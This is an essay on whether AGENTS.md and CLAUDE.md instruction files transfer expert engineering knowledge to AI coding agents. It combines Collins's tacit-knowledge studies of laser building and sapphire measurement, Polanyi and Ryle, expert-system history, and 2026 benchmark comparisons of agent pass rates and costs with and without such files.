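# Agent instruction files and the transfer of expert engineering knowledge to AI coding agents

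## Instruction files, expert knowledge and what would count as transfer

An agent instruction file is a text file that developers keep in a project for AI coding agents to read before they start work. The most common names are AGENTS.md, which most agents accept, and CLAUDE.md, which is used by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. These files usually contain build commands, coding conventions and a description of the project. Developers can write anything in them, including what a specialist knows about making a program fast. Testing whether this brings an agent's work closer to the specialist's requires a definition of success.

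A coding agent consists of a language model and a harness, the program around the model. For *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven harnesses and found the same loop at the centre of each. The model receives a text that describes the task and answers with an action, such as a command to run or an edit to a file. The harness carries out the action and adds the output to the text, which the model reads before choosing its next action. The loop repeats until the model finishes or reaches a limit. Mini-SWE-Agent, the smallest of the eleven, needs roughly 100 lines of code and a single tool, the command line.

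By default, the model carries nothing over from one session to the next. If an agent found yesterday that a test needs a local database, today's session starts without that information unless a person or the agent wrote it down.

### How the text reaches the agent

The harness looks for files with certain names and copies their text into the context window, the text that the model can take into account at once. Each tool searches differently. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, starts at the project root and works down to the directory where the user launched it, according to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*. It takes at most one file from each directory and joins them in that order, up to a default total of 32 KiB, or about 5,000 English words. When Claude Code starts, it loads the files in the launch directory and every directory above it. It adds a subdirectory's file only when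 the model opens or edits something there. Since September 2026 it has also read AGENTS.md, but by default only if it finds no CLAUDE.md in or above the launch directory. GitHub's Copilot agent accepts AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md, GEMINI.md and GitHub's own formats, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now supports AGENTS.md custom instructions* (2025).

Nested files let one part of a large project have its own rules. OpenAI's main repository (a project's folder together with its history) once held 88 AGENTS.md files. According to the AGENTS.md website, the file closest to the edited code takes precedence in a conflict, and an explicit request from the user overrides every file. However, Codex and Claude Code usually place the root text and the nested text one after the other in the same context window, so the later text overrides the earlier text only if the model treats it that way. Anthropic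 warns in its documentation that Claude "may pick one arbitrarily" when two instructions contradict each other.

An instruction file that is always loaded takes up room in every session, even when it has nothing to do with the task. Anthropic advises developers to keep each file under 200 lines because the model follows longer files less reliably. Material that only some tasks need can go in a skill. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes a skill as a folder with a file named SKILL.md, which opens with a name and a short description. The harness puts only the name and description into the context window at the start. If the model judges from the description that the skill fits the task, it opens the rest of SKILL.md and may then open other files or run scripts in the folder. A skill can therefore hold far more than an instruction file, but the model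 may never open it, whereas an instruction file at the root is always loaded.

Neither kind of text binds the agent. Claude Code passes CLAUDE.md to the model as a message alongside the user's request, and Anthropic calls the content "context, not enforced configuration". A developer who needs a guarantee has to use something else, such as a permission setting that blocks a command, or a hook (a script that the harness runs at a fixed point regardless of what the model chooses). Sharma (2026) points out in *The Exponential Rise of Agent Instruction Files* that when the rules exist only as text, nothing in the agent checks that it kept them, and that in practice agents keep some rules every time and others never.

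AGENTS.md has no required fields. The following invented example is for a program that passes messages between servers:

```
# AGENTS.md

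## Build and test
- Run `cmake --build --preset release`, then `ctest --preset release`.

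## Style
- End the names of private members with an underscore: `buffer_`.

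## Architecture
- Code in `src/codec/` must never include headers from `src/storage/`.

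## Performance
- Never allocate memory in `src/dispatch/`. Take buffers from `BufferPool`.
```

An agent can copy the build command and run it, and a simple script could check the style rule and the ban on including storage headers. The performance rule depends on knowledge that isn't in the file. Suppose that `src/dispatch/` is the hot path, the code that runs on every message. Allocating memory there is usually quick, but occasionally the program has to wait for another thread or the operating system, which delays the message. These rare waits raise the tail latency, the delay of the slowest few messages. The engineer who wrote the rule presumably knew this, and also knew that allocating memory at start-up, before any message arrives, does no harm.

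### Spread and contents

OpenAI devised AGENTS.md to give Codex a predictable place to find a project's instructions. It released the format in August 2025 and handed it over to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body under the Linux Foundation, on 9 December 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). Other toolmakers had their own formats by then. Microsoft's code editor VS Code had supported an instruction file for Copilot since November 2024.

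Sharma searched GitHub, the largest host of public code, on 27 November 2026 and found 1.4 million AGENTS.md files, about 70 times the figure of August 2025. About 719,000 were at the root of a repository, and the rest were in subfolders. There were also 1.1 million CLAUDE.md files. Of the 100 repositories with the most stars (GitHub's bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity), 52 had some kind of instruction file, including the Linux kernel. OpenAI, however, deleted the root AGENTS.md from Codex's own repository at the end of September.

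The share of projects with such a file depends heavily on which projects are counted. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) found a root AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in 26.3% of 22,854 active repositories with at least 1,000 stars, checked in October 2026. *GHAgentFiles* (Cardoen, Mens and Decan) did not select for stars and also counted skills and other agent files. It found such files in the histories of 27,717 of 165,281 active repositories (17%) in July. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026) sampled only projects that had already received code from agents, and reports 66.2% for the more popular half of the sample and 50.2% for the rest.

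Zarzycki's breakdown by language matters for high-performance work. TypeScript, a web development language, has the highest figure at 40.8%. C++ and C, the traditional languages of low-latency software, are at 17.4% and 13.0%, with C the lowest of all. Rust, a newer language for similar purposes, is at 32.7%.

Developers mostly put practical information in instruction files. Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, collected 2,303 files and labelled a sample of 332 by hand. Instructions on testing appeared in 75.9% of the sample, implementation details such as code style in 70.8%, architecture in 68.1%, and building and running the program in 63.0%. Performance appeared in only 14.5%, under a label that also covers quality assurance. One file in the collection lists a test command with its usual duration, about two seconds, and forbids the agent to cancel it. This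 information is useful but has little to do with specialist expertise.

A year later, Zarzycki's census used language models to classify individual statements. In the average repository, 52.6% of statements were rules, 29.8% were descriptions, and the rest were references such as commands and pointers to other documents. Of the statements that direct the agent to do or avoid something, 74.0% gave no reason, and only 10.8% of repositories cited an incident or other evidence for any of their rules. In a check of 60 statements, the models and the human reviewer agreed on rule versus description in 82–83% of the cases they could compare. An error of that size would not change the overall finding of many rules and few explanations. The invented performance rule above is typical in that it gives no reason.

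Instruction files in the same project can also become inconsistent. Shanto and colleagues compared 386 pairs of matching sections from projects with several instruction file formats and judged that 16.1% gave divergent guidance. In Dawarich, an application for tracking one's location history, AGENTS.md prescribes one tool for formatting JavaScript and CLAUDE.md prescribes another. The problem may be smaller among popular projects, where Zarzycki found that most repositories with both files use one only to point to the other.

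These counts don't show whether the files work. In *Measuring AGENTS.md*, written for the foundation that now looks after the format, Griffiths (2026) concedes that "adoption isn't evidence".

### Five kinds of expert knowledge

"Expert knowledge" covers at least five things worth distinguishing, and a text may convey some of them better than others. The examples again use the message-passing program.

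| Kind of knowledge | Example |
|---|---|
| Local facts | Buffers in this project come from `BufferPool`. |
| General rules | Allocating memory on a hot path raises tail latency. |
| Procedures | To trace a delay, record a run under load, pick out the slowest messages, find what each one waited for, change one thing and measure again. |
| Applicability conditions | A pool of ready-made buffers pays off when messages are of similar size. If a few are enormous, it wastes memory. |
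| Skill in carrying out a plan | Writing a pool that several threads can share without ever handing the same buffer to two of them. |

*SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of skills for AI agents, offers a formal counterpart to part of this division. It defines a skill as four components, S = (C, π, T, R). The applicability condition C takes the agent's observations and goal and returns yes or no. The policy π picks the next action, given the observations and the history so far. T determines when to stop, and R is the name and format by which an agent or another program calls the skill. The survey also separates memory for facts from memory for procedures, and compares this to the distinction in psychology between knowing that something is so and knowing how to do it.

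Component C, the applicability condition, deserves the most attention here. It is trivial for a naming convention, which always applies, but for an optimisation it may depend on the processor, the size of the data and the pattern of the load. The expert may have learned it from years of measurements without stating it. Some developers try to write such conditions down. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues quote a file according to which the compiler of React, a library for building web pages, now makes most small optimisations automatically, and manual work should be reserved for heavy computations and complex data transformations. The agent must still judge which computations are heavy enough to optimise manually.

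An agent can have a correct plan and know every relevant fact about the project, but still lack the skill to execute the plan, and so write a buffer pool that fails once in a million messages. Some evidence suggests that this kind of failure is common. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) ran two agents on 17 real tasks and attributed their failures to a lack of implementation skill rather than missing knowledge of the repository. If that holds more widely, better files of the usual kind would not prevent those failures. However, the study covers only three Python projects, and the files were ordinary style guides and architectural notes. An expert's notes on a hard technical problem could have a different effect. The question of how much of this skill is tacit, meaning that people use it but have not written it down or cannot, predates coding agents.

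### What counts as transfer

Transfer, in the sense needed here, is an improvement in an agent's work that is caused by written material and absent without it. For a given task and a given measure of quality, it is the difference

transfer = average score with the text − average score without the text

where the model, the harness, the tools and the time allowed stay the same. The averages matter because an agent given the same task twice often produces two different programs. Suppose an agent passes all the tests in 50 of 100 attempts without a file and in 55 of 100 with it. The estimated transfer is 5 percentage points, but a gap of that size could easily arise by chance from so few attempts. The difference can also be negative, for instance when a file recommends an optimisation that does not suit the machine.

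The choice of measure also matters. A file may make the resulting program faster without changing the pass rate, or it may change neither and save the agent some work. Khatri saw the second outcome when one way of supplying the files reduced the number of wasted runs of the full test suite, with no measurable gain in correctness. That saving may be useful, and it is transfer of a sort, but it gives no reason to believe that the agent's results are any closer to an expert's.

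This definition rules out two kinds of evidence that people readily accept. The first is evidence that an agent follows its instruction file, which it may do without improving at anything the file's author would call expertise. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues looked at a project that had added an indentation rule to its CLAUDE.md, and found that the share of the agent's new lines that broke the rule fell from 60.82% to 11.03%. They note that two such case studies cannot establish cause, and other things may well have changed in the project in the meantime. But even if the rule caused the entire drop, indenting lines by four spaces does not make a program more correct or faster.

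The other is expert work by an agent that had a file but did not need it. Models are trained on a great deal of public writing about programming, which commonly advises against allocating memory on a hot path. An agent that follows this advice with the invented AGENTS.md above would quite possibly have followed it without the file. If so, the file transferred nothing, however good the code, but finding out requires the second run.

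By the same reasoning, an instruction file helps most when it contains information that the model did not learn in training and cannot easily find in the project. This standard is hard for many existing files to meet. Zarzycki found signs of an automatic generator in 15.8% of the instruction sets in the census. Such a generator reads the code and records what it finds, most of which the next agent could also find by reading the code. For this reason, Anthropic's checking tool for CLAUDE.md suggests cutting directory layouts, dependency lists and architecture overviews, and keeping pitfalls, reasons and conventions that differ from the usual ones.

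## Building a laser from written instructions: what human experts could not write down

An instruction file can contain only what its author can write down. Sociologists and philosophers have long studied this limit in people, and one of their standard cases is a study of laser building. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins traced how seven British laboratories tried to copy a new laser design. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone.

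### The laser and its copies

The TEA (transversely excited atmospheric pressure) laser runs on carbon dioxide at about the pressure of ordinary air. Earlier gas lasers needed much lower pressures. In denser gas, the electric current that powers the laser tends to collapse into a narrow arc instead of spreading evenly. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, solved this by using pulses too short for an arc to form and running the current across the laser instead of along it. Origin announced the device in early 1970. It was neither large nor expensive, with equipment costing between £500 and £2,000. Anyone who had already built the simpler version of the laser could build another in a few days.

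In the summer of 1971 Collins found the seven laboratories by asking each one who else was building a TEA laser. A questionnaire to every physics department in the country, a check of grant applications and a search of the literature found no others. He interviewed the builders, and later people at the North American laboratories that had helped them. The laser suited this kind of study because it was obvious when one worked. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins recalled that the beam from a working laser made the laboratory wall smoke.

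The first journal article came out in June 1970, and many more followed. The early articles mainly established who had been first. A member of Origin told Collins that there is "always enough to show that you've done it" in an article, but never enough for anyone else to do it. Several groups tried and failed to build the laser from articles, preprints and internal reports.

The laboratories that succeeded had all been in contact with one that already had a working laser. They visited, telephoned or exchanged staff, and in four of the twelve links that Collins mapped, a person moved for a longer period. One visit was often not enough, and builders who failed after returning home called or travelled again. It also mattered whether the informant had built the laser. Two respondents described trying to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built it, and neither attempt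 worked.

Secrecy explains part of this. The universities saw each other as competitors, and some scientists answered visitors' questions without volunteering anything, so visitors learned only what they knew to ask about. But the experts also did not know which details mattered. A scientist at Origin realised that another laboratory's laser worked because of its transformer's inductance (the tendency of a circuit to resist changes in current), but only because of earlier experience. At the time, people thought this property was insignificant.

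Collins gave Physics Today a similar example. A wire connects the laser's large capacitor, which stores electric charge, to the upper electrode. A circuit diagram shows the connection but not its length. Builders who had only the diagram naturally stood the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long and its inductance too high for the laser to work. Those who had visited a successful laboratory built a complicated metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

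Experts could also ask for more precision than the laser needed. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that builders had to machine them very precisely. One British group found this impossible. Another filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail; both lasers worked. Collins estimates that the first group could have saved six months and £2,000 by talking to its neighbours.

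Seven laboratories in one new field are a small sample, and Collins concedes that the field was probably unusually suitable for making his point. The written instructions were also improving. One later article included scale drawings, part numbers and directions for making a special tool. An American group that set out to follow it first telephoned the authors to check the tolerances, and changed the electrode material after the call. Collins published before the outcome was clear.

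### Polanyi and Ryle

This kind of knowledge is usually called tacit, a term from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. Collins had never heard of Polanyi until a referee pointed out that the laser paper was about tacit knowledge.

*Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) begins with the claim that "there are things that we know but cannot tell". A cyclist stays upright without being able to explain how, and may even have a wrong theory about it. In Polanyi's account, a skilled person attends to the whole performance and relies on its parts without attending to them. Attending to the parts instead spoils the performance, as when a batsman looks at the bat and misses the ball.

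Polanyi did not think that science has nothing to say about such skills. He gave a formula for cycling himself. To correct a lean of angle α at speed v, the rider must steer into a curve whose radius r satisfies

r ∝ v² / α

The radius of the turn must halve if the lean doubles, and quadruple if the speed doubles. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a critique of Collins's later work, quotes this formula and Collins's comment that no human can ride a bicycle by using it, though a robot with much faster reactions might.

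People do teach skills, but Polanyi argues that a lesson depends on the pupil's own intelligent effort to carry out the instructions. To that extent, the teacher has not defined what the pupil must do, and a pupil who succeeds has discovered something the teacher could not put into words. For example, medical students learn to recognise the symptoms of a disease at the bedside, even though they can read about them in a textbook.

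The philosopher Gilbert Ryle had already set out the related distinction between knowing that and knowing how in 1945. He imagined a clever chess player who tells a poor one every rule and tip he can think of. The poor player memorises them all and still plays badly. Adding a rule about when to use the others would not solve the problem, because the player would have to apply that rule intelligently too, which would call for another rule, and so on. At some point the reader of any instructions must be able to apply them without further rules. The same is true of applicability conditions in an instruction file. A model told to use a buffer pool for messages of similar size must still judge what counts as similar.

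### Relational, somatic and collective knowledge

Collins came to think that his early writing had failed to distinguish three kinds of tacit knowledge. In his 2010 book, *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, he separated them by what stops people from writing them down.

In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins describes relational tacit knowledge as knowledge that is unwritten for no deep reason. Someone may be keeping it secret, or may not realise what the other person needs to hear. People can put this knowledge into words, at least a bit at a time, once they know which bit is missing. Collins says much of what the laser builders had to learn from each other was of this kind.

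Somatic tacit knowledge, such as how to cycle or touch-type, depends on the human body and brain. Skilled typists slow down when they think about where the keys are. Scientists may be able to describe such a skill, and a machine may perform the same task in a different way.

Collective tacit knowledge depends on judgements that people learn by living in a community. In Collins's example of a master baker, a machine can take over much of the work but cannot judge whether the finished product is good enough. Collins cannot foresee a way to write this knowledge down, though he allows that a future scientific explanation of social life might provide one. Most real activities, including baking, involve all three kinds of tacit knowledge at once.

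A later case shows how knowledge can fail to spread even when part of it is published. For about twenty years, physicists at Moscow State University reported quality factors (Q) of up to 4 × 10⁸ for sapphire, a candidate material for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors. A higher Q means that vibrations die away more slowly. Until 1999, no Western laboratory had measured a Q above about 5 × 10⁷ in sapphire. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes how a group in Glasgow exceeded 10⁸ after a week in Moscow and two week-long visits from a Moscow physicist.

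The experimenter hangs a small crystal from a thread in a vacuum, makes it vibrate and times the decay. Any energy that escapes into the thread makes the result too low. The Moscow group had already written in a book that a fatty film, such as pork fat, was important where the thread touches the crystal, but there are no words for the right amount. The visitor sometimes greased the thread by running it behind his ear. The same book had a diagram with a very short thread. Keeping the thread that short turned out to save a great deal of work, but a reader could easily have assumed the diagram was not to scale.

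The Glasgow physicists said the main thing they learned was patience. They used to accept a Q if several runs in a morning gave the same value. The visitor kept making tiny changes for days before he believed a result. Collins suggests that scientific papers should include this kind of information. A report might state that the first success took 17 months and some 165 runs, and that a new sample now takes about seven.

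### Expert systems

From the 1970s, artificial intelligence researchers tried to put specialists' knowledge into programs, usually as if–then rules. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, define an expert system as a program that solves problems by applying substantial knowledge of a specific area. One of the first, in 1974, controlled a small steam engine. According to *Advanced Information Systems*, its builders directly encoded control strategies that people had expressed in words. One rule was roughly to cut the heat sharply if the pressure was far too high and not already falling fast. The project was a study of machine learning, and the rules were originally meant to give the learning program a head start.

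Building expert systems for medicine and engineering required long interviews. A knowledge engineer, the person who built the system, asked an expert to talk through real cases and turned the answers into rules. The engineer then ran the program on more cases. When the expert rejected a conclusion, the engineer asked why and added or changed a rule. Researchers at Stanford University used this method to build MYCIN, which recommended antibiotics for serious infections and eventually had about 500 rules. In 1979 Victor Yu and colleagues reported a test on ten cases of meningitis, in which eight specialists judged treatments without knowing which came from the program. They rated 65% of MYCIN's treatments acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five members of Stanford's medical faculty.

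A few hundred written rules were enough for MYCIN to match specialists on a real problem. However, the problem was narrow, a doctor still had to examine the patient and type in the findings, and MYCIN never went into routine use. Bobrow and colleagues observe that expert systems often owe their success to a narrow focus.

In 1977, Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist and a leader of this research, called acquiring knowledge the field's bottleneck. In his view, a program's performance depended mainly on how much specialised knowledge it had, and much less on how cleverly it reasoned. But engineers could obtain that knowledge only slowly, one rule at a time, from experts who had rarely put it into words.

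Language models have removed part of the bottleneck. They can read ordinary prose, so nobody has to translate an expert's notes into formal rules. Someone must still find out which parts of the expert's knowledge the model lacks.

### Unwritten or unwritable?

Some tacit knowledge can be written down. The length of the laser's wire, for example, fits in one sentence. Soler and Zwart (2015), in *Collins's Taxonomy of Tacit Knowledge*, recommend specifying for whom and when knowledge is tacit or explicit. They also discuss whether knowledge can move from one of Collins's categories to another. The laser builders' knowledge did not stay scattered for long. Maggs, in *A high stability TEA CO2 laser system*, recalls trying to bring together everything people knew about TEA laser design in 1974.

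*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* questions whether the wire is an example of knowledge at all. Scientists who used a short wire because they were copying a working laser, without knowing that the wire's length mattered, do not seem to have known anything about the wire. This is a fair point, and it means that no interview with those scientists could have revealed that the wire had to be short. Yet anyone who copied one of their lasers closely enough would have used a short wire too.

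Other critics question the evidence and the categories. Pinch (2013) asks whether some of Collins's examples support his conclusions. Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, argues that a social account of how people understand and interpret things can explain what collective tacit knowledge was supposed to explain. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, points out that people have used the distinction between tacit and explicit knowledge strategically, in labour conflicts and to protect the autonomy of professions. An expert may therefore have an interest in saying that a skill is impossible to write down. Nature's *A little knowledge* (2014), an editorial on the sapphire case, calls the significance of expertise passed on by direct contact "moot".

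For coding agents, the most important objection is that learners can experiment. Collins accepts that a laboratory could reinvent the laser without help. A British government laboratory and a French one were at most six months behind Origin with the more advanced version. In the sapphire case, he mentions an Australian group that reported an independent replication using tungsten wire in July 1999.

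Experiments help only if the learner can recognise success. Collins told Physics Today that when he turned to the gravitational-wave detectors of the early 1970s, he could not tell which of them worked. The physicists had no clear sign of success like the smoking wall, and were still arguing about whether a good detector should be detecting anything.

### Predictions for a coding agent

A coding agent is roughly in the position of a laboratory that has the articles and a workbench. It can read, build, run and measure, but it cannot spend a week beside the expert. It can also read the expert's code, which is a little like looking at a working laser. Collins's categories lead to different expectations about what an instruction file can do for the agent.

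Instruction files should help most with relational knowledge. In the message-passing program described earlier, a single sentence could tell the agent that `src/dispatch/` runs on every message, but the author may leave it out because every colleague knows it. Knowledge engineers found such gaps by running their program and asking the expert about its mistakes, and a developer can find them by watching an agent fail. This should work better than asking an expert to write down everything important in one sitting.

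If an expert doesn't know that a detail matters, they won't put it in written instructions, but example code may still contain it. An agent that copies a fast program could reproduce a helpful memory layout that its author chose by luck. It could also copy features that don't affect speed or that helped only on the original machine. The agent can tell which features help by changing one at a time and measuring whether the speed changes.

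The somatic category should cause little trouble, because programming makes few demands on the body. Some human limits may also disappear. An engineer's feel for the right buffer size matters less if an agent can test fifty sizes in a few minutes, and an agent, like the robot on the bicycle, can apply a formula that would be too laborious for a person. The closest counterpart to a trained body is the ability the model acquired in training. Judging by Ryle's example of the chess player, an instruction file adds little to that ability. A model that cannot write a multithreaded buffer pool will probably not learn to do so from a page of advice.

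How well files can transfer collective knowledge is harder to predict. A file can record what a team has already decided, but not how it would judge a new case, such as whether a 2% gain in speed justifies code that most colleagues find hard to read. No benchmark can settle that either. Models were trained on many programmers' arguments about such trade-offs and may have learned some of the profession's judgement, but they are less likely to have learned the views of a particular team. Files should therefore help in cases similar to those they cover and become less useful as cases differ more.

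The better an agent's measurements are, the more it can rediscover for itself. Tail latency, the delay of the slowest messages, is harder to measure than average speed because those messages are rare and a test may not reproduce the load that delays them. If the test is wrong, the agent can run hundreds of experiments and improve the wrong thing.

The sapphire case also suggests an easy addition to an instruction file, a note of what result is possible and how much work it took. An agent usually decides for itself when it has finished. Suppose its code handles a message in nine microseconds, and it reads in the file that an engineer got this down to three after forty experiments. The agent then has a reason to continue, even if the file does not include the engineer's method.

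## Fixing bugs in Python repositories with and without AGENTS.md

Measuring transfer requires running an agent on the same tasks with and without the instruction file. Several researchers published such comparisons in 2026, using merged pull requests from real projects. A merged pull request is a proposed change that a project's maintainers have reviewed and accepted into the code. The researchers returned a repository to its state just before the merge, described the change to an agent and let the agent attempt it.

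The earliest of the three main studies found that AGENTS.md made an agent faster, but the study did not test whether the agent's code worked. The two later studies tested this on Python projects only and found little or no change in the pass rate.

### Shorter runs

In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Codex on tasks drawn from 124 small pull requests in ten repositories. Each pull request changed at most 100 lines and five files. Each repository's only instruction file was an AGENTS.md at the root, and the researchers chose files that described the project, its structure and its conventions. Many pull requests had no usable description, so a language model read each finished change and wrote a task in the style of a bug report based on it. Codex, running GPT-5.2-Codex, then attempted each task with the AGENTS.md in place and with it deleted.

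With AGENTS.md, the median time per task fell by 28.64%, from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds, and the median output fell by 16.58%, from 2,925 to 2,440 tokens (words or parts of words). Both differences were statistically significant. The median input, which is the text the model had to read, was 3.4% larger with the file, but the mean was almost 10% smaller. Lulla and colleagues infer that the file saved tokens mainly on a few runs with very high token use.

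Lulla and colleagues did not run tests on the agent's changes. They compared 50 of them with the developers' versions, but only to confirm that the agent had made a serious attempt. We therefore can't tell how the agent saved time. It may have used the file to find things with less searching, without making its changes worse, or it may have skipped a check that would have caught a bug. Lulla and colleagues suspect that the file reduced the agent's exploration, and planned to analyse its logs to find out.

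A smaller test by Griffiths supports the first explanation, and also shows how noisy such measurements are. Griffiths gave GitHub's Copilot two tasks in a VS Code extension, with and without a twelve-line AGENTS.md. After one run of the harder task in each condition, the file seemed to make the agent 44% slower. But after five runs each, the median time with the file was 9–10% shorter on the harder task and 27% shorter on the easier one. In two of the five runs of the harder task without the file, the agent lost time finding its way around the project again or built a production version that nobody had asked for, but it did neither in any run with the file.

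### CTXBENCH

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Raychev and colleagues, 2026), a study from ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar, checked correctness as well as cost. The usual benchmark for this kind of work is SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from popular Python projects. None of the projects in its shorter version, SWE-bench Lite, has an instruction file written by its developers, so the researchers built a second benchmark, CTXBENCH, from projects that do.

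The researchers searched GitHub for Python projects with an instruction file at the root, a test suite and at least 400 pull requests. Codex with GPT-5.2 then selected pull requests whose effect a test could check, got each project's existing tests running, wrote a detailed description of each task and wrote new tests for it. The new tests had to fail on the old code and pass on the developers' own solution. The researchers inspected every task, and for 25 of them they removed tests that were too strict, such as those that checked the exact wording of an error message. Of 5,694 pull requests in 12 repositories, 138 became tasks. The developers' instruction files averaged 641 words, and the shortest had 24.

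Each agent attempted each task once in each of three conditions: with no instruction file, with a file that the agent had generated using its own set-up command, and with the developers' file as it stood at the time. The researchers also ran the first two conditions on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. These are the pass rates on CTXBENCH:

| Agent and model | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
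|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
| Average | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

On average, the developers' files raised the pass rate by 2.4 percentage points. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the files had no effect, was 0.21. Generated files lowered the pass rate by 1.8 points on CTXBENCH (p = 0.37) and by about half a point on SWE-bench Lite (p = 0.87). Only the 4.2-point gap between developers' files and generated ones had a p-value below the customary threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.038). With four comparisons, one such result would not be very surprising even if the files all performed equally well.

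The percentages correspond to 329 successes in 552 attempts without a file and 342 in 552 with the developers' files. Qwen3-30B-Coder, the weakest of the four models, solved 11 more tasks with the files, which is most of the net gain of 13, while Claude Code solved four fewer. A weaker model might well benefit more from a file, but one attempt at each of 138 tasks is too little to establish this.

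The figures usually quoted come from the study's first version, published in February 2026, in which developers' files improved performance by 4% and generated files reduced it by 3%. These were apparently relative changes, because a rise from 59.6% to 62.0% is 2.4 percentage points but about 4% of the starting value. The Decoder's *Context files for coding agents often don't help* reported the gain as about 4 percentage points, which makes it look larger. The first version also concluded that instruction files tend to lower the pass rate, and *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (2026) still cited that conclusion in October. In the revised paper, Gloaguen and colleagues conclude only that the files do not generally improve the pass rate.

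The evidence on cost is stronger. Generated files raised the average cost of running the model by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on CTXBENCH, and the developers' files raised it by about 19%. All three increases were statistically significant, as were the increases in the number of steps. This seems to contradict the savings that Lulla and colleagues measured. The choice of agent doesn't obviously explain the difference, since both studies tested Codex with a version of GPT-5.2, and in CTXBENCH the developers' files raised its average cost from $0.38 to $0.54 per task. However, Lulla and colleagues used smaller changes, selected the instruction files for their content, and measured time and tokens rather than money. Any of these differences could matter, but neither study separates their effects.

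### What agents did with the files

Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents usually followed the instruction files, so ignored instructions probably don't explain why the pass rate stayed flat. Agents used uv, a tool for installing Python packages and running programs, an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times when it did not. For tools specific to one repository, the figures were 2.5 and less than 0.05. Part of this difference could come from the projects themselves, because a project that uses uv is more likely to mention it. But agents also used these tools more with a file than without one.

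With an instruction file, agents also ran more tests, searched the code more often and read more of it. When given the developers' files, GPT-5.2 produced 20% more reasoning tokens, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting. Agents did this extra work and adopted each project's tools and habits, but they did not become clearly better at fixing its bugs.

Descriptions of the code were particularly disappointing as a way to help agents find the relevant files. Eight of the twelve developer-written files include an overview of the codebase, as do nearly all the files generated by three of the four models. Yet instruction files did not noticeably reduce the number of steps an agent took before it first touched a file that the developers had changed in their own solution. GPT-5.1 mini even took longer with them. It searched for the instruction file and read it, sometimes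 more than once, although the harness had already put the text in its context window.

Another experiment leaves some doubt about overviews. The researchers removed one kind of content at a time from the generated files and reran GPT-5.2. Without the overview, its pass rate fell from 68.1% to 62.3% on CTXBENCH, a loss of eight tasks (p = 0.15), and hardly changed on SWE-bench Lite. Removing the testing instructions cut the cost on CTXBENCH by 21% and had no clear effect on the pass rate.

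Most of what a generated file contains is available elsewhere in the project. To test the effect of this overlap, Gloaguen and colleagues deleted all other documentation, including READMEs and example code, after the agents had generated their files. Without that documentation, the generated files raised the pass rate by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. The agents could read the documentation while writing their files, so the files presumably kept some of it in shortened form. The result fits the idea that an instruction file helps only with information the agent cannot easily get elsewhere. It may also explain why some developers see a clear benefit, since many small projects have almost no documentation.

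### Is a small gain worth having?

Many developers were unconvinced by the study's pessimistic conclusions. In a February 2026 Hacker News thread, *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, the commenter deaux argued that a 4% improvement from a simple text file was "massive" and made such a file a must-have. Niels Mündler, one of the study's authors, replied that the gain would be huge if it were consistent, but that Sonnet 4.5 had done worse with the developers' files. Another commenter asked whether the gain was just noise, which is possible given the p-value of 0.21 in the revised paper.

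Deaux has a point about the value of a small gain, if there is one. By the figures in the revised paper, the developers' files added about 8.5 cents to the average cost of a CTXBENCH task. If the files caused the 13 extra successes, each one cost about $3.60. A programmer would charge far more to fix a bug, though someone also has to write and maintain the file. The benchmark is too small to tell whether the gain is real, but a company that runs agents thousands of times a week could reasonably act on weaker evidence than a scientific paper needs.

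Other commenters said that the researchers had measured the wrong thing. One developer, who runs several agents on a shared codebase, uses AGENTS.md to record the patterns a team has settled on after long debates. Without the file, the developer wrote, the agent's code passes the tests but "violates every convention". CTXBENCH could not detect this difference because the researchers asked for tests that any correct solution would pass, and removed requirements that were too specific. This is sensible for judging whether a bug is fixed, but it leaves much of what a team might want from an instruction file unmeasured.

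The test pass rate also doesn't measure how fast the code runs. In the message-passing program from earlier, an agent could write code that allocates memory on the hot path and passes every test but still delays one message in a thousand. Gloaguen and colleagues list the efficiency of the resulting code as future work. They recommend writing instruction files by hand and limiting them to requirements that are not in the README, such as unusual conventions.

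The developers' evidence also has problems. One commenter in the thread suspected self-deception, because adjusting the rules always felt productive and the model always agreed that the new version would work better, but the same failures kept coming back. Another commenter, pamelafox, guards against this by adding information to AGENTS.md only after an agent has failed at a task, then undoing the agent's changes and rerunning the task to see whether the result improves.

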